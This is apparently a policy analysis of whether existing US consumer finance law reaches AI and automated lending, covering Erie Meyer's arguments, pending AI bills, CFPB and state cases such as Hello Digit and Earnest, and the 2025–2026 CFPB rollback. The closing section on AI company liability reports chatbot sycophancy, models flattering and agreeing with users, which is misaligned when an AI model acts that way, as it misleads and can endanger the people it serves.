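| What Consumer Reports wants | What ECOA, the FCRA and the UDAAP ban provide |
|---|---|
| Testing for bias and accuracy before a product's release and periodically afterward | No express duty to test before release |
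| Useful information both before and after a decision | Specific reasons, but only after a refusal or worse terms |
| A right to correct and appeal decisions | A right to dispute errors in a consumer report, but none to appeal a lender's decision |
| A right for individuals to sue, or well-funded state enforcement | Individual lawsuits under ECOA and much of the FCRA, but not under the federal UDAAP ban |

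The CFA has moved in the same direction. In January 2026 it released a model chatbot bill for state legislatures, and by July lawmakers had introduced it in seven states, including Arizona and Vermont (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). A version for the US House followed that month. The federation has also asked Congress for a privacy law that would limit the data companies collect and let individuals sue. Its broader program, *Kitchen Table AI Policy*, covers privacy, personal autonomy, fairness, safety, affordability and "sanity." Much of this is outside consumer finance, so the CFPB could not achieve it even with perfect enforcement.

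### Whether existing law is enough

The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a center-left think tank, argued from a premise close to Meyer's that fraudulent, unfair or deceptive uses of AI are "already unlawful," as with any other software, and that state enforcers have the tools they need. It drew the opposite conclusion from the consumer groups and opposed AI bills that would let individuals bring lawsuits, which it called "vigilante actions."

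The think tank's argument conflates the claim that existing law applies to AI with the claim that existing law suffices. The first means that a company can't escape a duty by using AI to do what the duty covers. The second requires the old duties to cover every harm worth preventing, and somebody to have the authority, staff and will to enforce them. The first can be true when the second is false. If a bank uses an in-house model to refuse a loan, ECOA applies fully, but the customer may have no FCRA right to see and dispute what the model used.

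Meyer's statements support the first claim. In 2023 she denied that the law excludes any technology, and in 2026 she noted that things people want to ban "might actually already be illegal." Her use of "might" allows for conduct that is legal but should not be. Her remark that "every law is an AI law" comes closest to the second claim, because she aimed it at people who ask which laws should govern AI someday. But she was arguing against waiting, and a person can enforce existing laws while asking Congress for better ones.

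Ben Winters, for example, thinks that existing law applies to AI but is not enough. In 2023 he rejected the idea that AI was entirely unregulated. He is now the CFA's director of AI and data privacy and campaigns for new legislation.

Meyer's premise also does little to support the Progressive Policy Institute's objection to private lawsuits. If deceptive uses of AI are already illegal, letting victims sue adds people who can enforce the existing standard of conduct without creating a new one. The think tank may have good reasons to oppose these lawsuits that do not depend on Meyer's premise, such as their cost.

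### What legislators want to add

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by one could bring product liability claims against the company responsible. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car and asked why the law should treat it differently (the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). His reasoning is very close to Meyer's argument for equal treatment, but the senators concluded that equal treatment required a new statute. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so it is uncertain whether existing product liability law covers AI.

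Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, went further in a discussion draft released in March 2026. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn (2026) called technology companies the "one exception" to the duty of care that other industries owe their customers. Her draft would create such a duty to protect children and require regular bias evaluations of high-risk AI systems. On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

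These bills mostly concern the companies that develop AI and the people it injures, while Meyer's cases mostly concern banks and lenders that use it. Apart from Blackburn's bias evaluations, the bills add little to what a lender already owes a borrower, which suggests that their sponsors see the biggest gap in the law outside lending.

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with an exception for "generally applicable" laws that treated AI the same way as comparable systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision that July.

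That exception nearly makes Meyer's premise law. A state could still have sued over a chatbot's false statement under its ordinary ban on deception, because that ban does not single out AI. But it would have lost most laws written specifically for AI, including the kind that Consumer Reports wants. States would give up little in such a deal if existing laws are enough to protect consumers, but they could lose a lot if those laws apply to AI without being sufficient.

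Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revived the idea in June 2026 with a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If courts read those words narrowly, states could still apply their general consumer laws to a lender that uses a model. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), Winters objected that the bill would in many cases prevent states from protecting people. Over 130 organizations signed a letter asking Congress to set a federal minimum that states could build on.

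Public Citizen complained that the bill addressed neither algorithmic discrimination nor consumer fraud. On Meyer's view, laws against fraud already cover AI, so leaving out fraud matters less than leaving out discrimination, given the doubts about disparate impact under federal law.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would combine an override of state AI laws with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs. The AI LEAD Act and other pending bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave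 Means for AI Policy* that the new Democratic majorities could bring a federal standard, but she does not expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

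## What enforcement from 2022 to 2026 shows

While Congress debated new bills, the CFPB, a state attorney general and two homeowners were already using existing laws to challenge automated decisions. Hardly anyone disputed the principle. When the CFPB repeated in January 2025 that consumer finance law has no exception for advanced technology, *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a post on the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor blog, replied that nobody in the industry was known to have suggested one. The harder questions are what each law covers, who can prove a violation, and whether enforcement will continue after the officials who began it leave.

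### Three cases about automated decisions

Hello Digit sold a savings app for $5 a month. Its algorithm analyzed each customer's checking account, calculated how much she could spare and moved the money automatically. The company promised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and said the company would repay any overdraft fees. But the tool routinely caused overdrafts. The CFPB found that the company had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017 and had often refused them.

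On August 10, 2022, the CFPB found in *Hello Digit, LLC* that the company had violated the Consumer Financial Protection Act by deceiving consumers. It fined Hello Digit $2.7 million and ordered it to pay the claims it had refused. A case summary on JD Supra puts the minimum repayment at $68,145. Hello Digit settled, consenting to the order without admitting or denying the allegations.

The case was fairly easy because Hello Digit had made specific promises that turned out to be false. The bureau only had to show that the algorithm did not do what the company had advertised, not that it was badly designed. Without the promises, the bureau would have needed to prove unfairness or abuse, which is harder.

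Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million in July 2025. The press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), presented this as a case about AI, but the settlement itself, *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office), describes older technology. Its main example of a discriminatory input is the "cohort default rate," the average rate of loan defaults for a particular college. The state alleged that using this rate to score applicants penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had dropped the rate from its refinancing model in September 2017, and that model was a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen by hand.

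That partly supports Meyer's claim, since the state applied the same law to a scorecard as it would to a neural network. But it is weak evidence of how well the law works when nobody can explain the model.

The allegations about adverse action notices are closer to her argument. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's staff picked reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu that left out some of the educational factors in its models, and that they chose another reason if the real one was missing. Later, Earnest allegedly used software to generate the reasons, and when the software failed to produce one, an employee had to guess why the model had refused the applicant. The CFPB's 2023 circular had warned against almost exactly this. Massachusetts settled two months after the bureau withdrew the circular, and could do so because the duty to explain a refusal comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The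 state treated a violation of ECOA as a violation of its own ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Earnest denied breaking any law.

No judge tested the legal theory in either settlement. A judge did rule in *Huskey*, the housing case that the CFPB cited in its 2024 letter, but only on whether the case could go ahead. Two Black homeowners claimed that State Farm's fraud-screening tools led it to treat Black customers' insurance claims with more suspicion. They relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which State Farm had asked 64% of Black customers for extra paperwork, compared with 46% of white customers. It had settled 30% of Black customers' claims within a month, compared with 39% of white customers' claims.

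In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023), a federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the homeowners' claims under two sections of the Fair Housing Act (FHA) and let them continue under a third, while acknowledging that they were "testing the FHA's boundaries." At that stage she had to take the homeowners' allegations as true. The Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact claims under the FHA in 2015. It has not done so for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so *Huskey* is of limited use against lenders who aren't covered by housing law.

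The case then slowed. According to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a magistrate judge noted in February 2024 that neither the homeowners nor the court knew whether the tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure." He told the parties to start by identifying the tools. They were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the first complaint. The homeowners have won no money, and no court has found that State Farm discriminated.

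### What examiners could find

CFPB examiners can ask a lender for its models, so they do not first have to prove that a model exists. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes the results. The bureau released it on the last Friday before the January 2025 inauguration, according to Troutman's *The FinReg Frontier*.

At credit card lenders, the examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants in approvals and pricing, and that some scoring models contributed to the gaps. The bureau's staff then looked for alternative models themselves, using open-source software that adjusts a model to reduce disparities. They kept each lender's credit strategy and type of machine-learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found versions that appeared to narrow the gaps meaningfully and predict about as well as the originals.

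This is the best evidence in favor of Meyer's approach. It also addresses Barocas and Selbst's worry that a biased model may be hard to challenge under discrimination law if it predicts well. If a fairer model with similar accuracy is usually available, a lender has a much weaker excuse. But the bureau published no approval rates or error rates, so readers can't tell whether an alternative raised the ratio between two groups' approval rates from 0.75 to 0.77 or to 0.95, or how much lost accuracy the staff still counted as "comparable."

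The findings about car loans concern carelessness more than bias. Some lenders used models with over a thousand variables and had no adequate process for checking beforehand whether any of the variables stood in for race or another protected characteristic. They kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much. They also had not checked whether their methods for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices gave accurate results.

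The bureau named no companies and announced no penalties. Examiners directed the lenders to test their models, write down the business need for each one and search for less discriminatory alternatives. The card lenders had begun to do this, and the bureau was still reviewing the car lenders' new policies. Blower and Rust had asked for anonymous case studies of this kind the year before. The bureau's examples help show what counts as too little testing, but they do not describe a search that passed, which a cautious lender would most want to see.

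*How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (Sherman, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) discusses how technical staff make such work possible. Edelson is a computer scientist who served as chief technologist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Meyer recalls lawyers who wanted to base a fine on how many people had seen a web page, but thought even the company could not know the number. She opened her browser's developer tools and showed them the code that was counting visitors.

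Companies also told her team that they had no records of a decision or couldn't produce them. Her staff would then ask which version control system the company used, the software that logs every change to its code. Edelson added that engineers normally keep these logs for years, so the answer to a factual question about a system almost certainly exists.

Meyer and Edelson were promoting a guide to hiring technologists and named no cases, so outsiders can't check how much the technologists changed the outcome. The January 2025 findings are stronger evidence because the CFPB credits teams that included technologists with finding the alternative models. Together, the two sources are decent evidence that a well-staffed agency can find problems in complex models. The evidence doesn't show whether the agency could prove those problems to a skeptical judge, because the lenders had no occasion to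 contest the findings in court.

### The CFPB after January 2025

New leaders with different priorities took over the follow-up and withdrew the two circulars on credit denials in May 2025. The bureau told Congress in a spring 2026 report that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). That standard is poorly suited to statistical models, which can disadvantage Black applicants even if no developer intended it.

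The new Regulation B makes that change binding. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists two other main changes. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricts the special credit programs that for-profit lenders may offer to disadvantaged groups. Orrick lists no change to the duty to give specific reasons. If examiners repeated the January 2025 reviews today, they could still fault a lender for sending out unverified reasons, but mostly not for ignoring a fairer model.

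Opponents are challenging the rule in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued the bureau and its acting director, Russell Vought, on May 27, according to the National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Rollback* (2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, which the Consumer Finance Monitor found noteworthy. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The Consumer Finance Monitor also predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, which "may well" side with the bureau because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims.

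The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A victory in either case might do little for people refused loans in the meantime, because ECOA protects creditors who relied in good faith on a CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes it down.

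The bureau still exists largely because judges stopped the administration from dismantling it. In June 2026, a federal appeals court blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of its staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September, a judge in Oregon ruled that the government's attempt to cut off the bureau's funding was unlawful, after two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). According to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*, the funding policy almost closed the agency in 2025 but has been suspended.

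Judges can protect jobs and funding much more easily than they can make an agency investigate anyone. Meyer told Sherman and colleagues in October 2025 that the bureau had fired and reinstated its technologists several times. They were still employed, but she understood from court records that managers were not letting them do work such as supervising big technology companies. This is a serious problem for an approach that relies so heavily on enforcement, because much of the enforcement stopped after the change of government even though the statutes stayed mostly intact.

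Complaints more than doubled, from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. The bureau blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers and announced changes to its complaint system (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). Meyer, by contrast, argued on her June 2026 call with The Capitol Forum that the real problem was what regulators did with the complaints. She expected 10 million that year.

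The bureau's explanation is plausible, because companies are unlikely to have become twice as bad in a year. But even if many complaints are mass-produced, others may still be true. The CFPB learned about chatbot doom loops from complaints, so a change that discourages genuine ones would leave a future bureau with fewer leads.

### The move to the states

States can act without the CFPB's permission. Most have what Meyer called a "mini FTC Act," a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices that the attorney general enforces. Massachusetts announced in April 2024 that its existing laws covered AI, more than a year before the Earnest settlement.

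She also thinks attorneys general are more responsive than federal officials, since voters elect almost all of them. When she worked for Ohio's attorney general, ten complaints on one topic were "huge news." By her estimate, about 20 attorneys general had some technical staff by October 2025. But she told Sherman and colleagues that in many states one person leads all the work on consumer protection and privacy. Such an office can settle with a student lender but would struggle to examine the models of every lender in the state, which the CFPB's supervisors could in principle do.

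### What did the executives know?

Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, turned from the banks that use AI to the companies that make it. She began with two shootings. The man who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had exchanged messages with ChatGPT, including about how many deaths would attract national coverage. The other was a school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account and alarmed employees had urged the company to intervene, but according to press reports that Meyer cites, it decided not to. She later told The Capitol Forum that OpenAI had banned the user, who then rejoined, and that the company eventually apologized to the town.

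Meyer wants prosecutors to ask, "What did these companies and executives know, and when?" rather than whether AI is alive or has a right to free speech. Her model is the federal case against the tobacco industry. As she tells it, the government won by proving what executives knew and did, rather than by explaining how a cigarette works. It showed that they knew about the danger and met at a New York hotel in 1953 to plan a public relations campaign to protect their profits.

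The comparison is useful because it tells investigators which documents to ask for. The evidence she offers so far is uneven, though:

- She writes that OpenAI knew its models were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered and agreed with users, before it released ChatGPT widely. She supports this with a remark by Altman that allowing "some falsehoods" can have advantages. But he was talking about whether a model should answer when it is unsure, which is a different problem.
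- OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a safety team. According to reporting in the *New Yorker*, the team got between 1% and 2%, and the company's former chief technology officer said the promise had "never been realistic." This is her strongest example of a false statement. However, it probably mattered more to investors and employees than to someone choosing a chatbot, so securities law may fit it better than consumer law.
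- She quotes OpenAI's own admission that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress." That helps to prove knowledge but hurts the comparison with tobacco, because OpenAI published the admission and withdrew the model.

Enforcers do not have to prove what anyone knew in an ordinary deception case. Hello Digit's promise would have been deceptive even if its executives had believed it. Knowledge matters more for fraud, criminal charges and the size of a penalty. Massachusetts repeatedly alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that it was breaking the law, which is the condition for civil penalties there. By asking about knowledge, Meyer is seeking more serious liability than she did in her work on banks, and enforcers would have to prove more to establish it.

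Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and Altman and sued on a theory of product liability. The state therefore has to persuade a court that a chatbot counts as a product and that its design was defective. Courts have disagreed about whether software in general is a product. In many states, a plaintiff proves a defective design by showing that a safer one was feasible. Meyer told The Capitol Forum that researchers who measured sycophancy had compared commercial chatbots with one that was not sycophantic, so companies can evidently build such chatbots. This argument closely resembles the search for a less discriminatory lending model, since both are ways to test whether the company passed up a workable alternative.

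Florida's suit might take years. In the tobacco case, the Justice Department sued in 1999 and did not win until 2006.

### Which remedies need new laws

Meyer's article also lists changes that she thinks would make chatbots safer, none of them "particularly high tech." Enforcers could already get versions of many of them from a single company:

| Remedy | What is possible under existing law |
|---|---|
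| Telling users that they talked to a model the company later withdrew | A settlement or court order could require it. The period-tracking app Flo had to notify users that it had shared their data. |
| Recalling a dangerous model | A court could order a company to stop offering it, if the state proves its case. |
| Better paths for whistleblowers | Earnest agreed to let staff report concerns about biased models without repercussions. |
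| Naming who is responsible for a launch | Earnest had to appoint someone to lead its oversight of models, which is similar. |
| Publishing test results before a launch | Earnest must test its lending models every year, but the settlement does not make it publish the results before using a model. |
| Tying executives' pay to safety | A company could agree to this in a settlement. A judge would be less likely to impose it. |

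Earnest accepted the settlement terms to avoid a lawsuit. A company that loses in court may face a narrower order, because judges usually tie a remedy to the violation. The terms also don't bind Earnest's competitors. Requiring every developer to publish test results before a launch, or creating a general power to recall chatbots, would almost certainly need legislation.

Meyer doubts companies will make the changes voluntarily if reducing sycophancy lowers revenue. In 2025, 42 attorneys general sent AI companies a detailed list of safeguards, which she believes the companies have largely ignored. The attorneys general can sue over broken promises and defective designs, but they cannot make the list law on their own.
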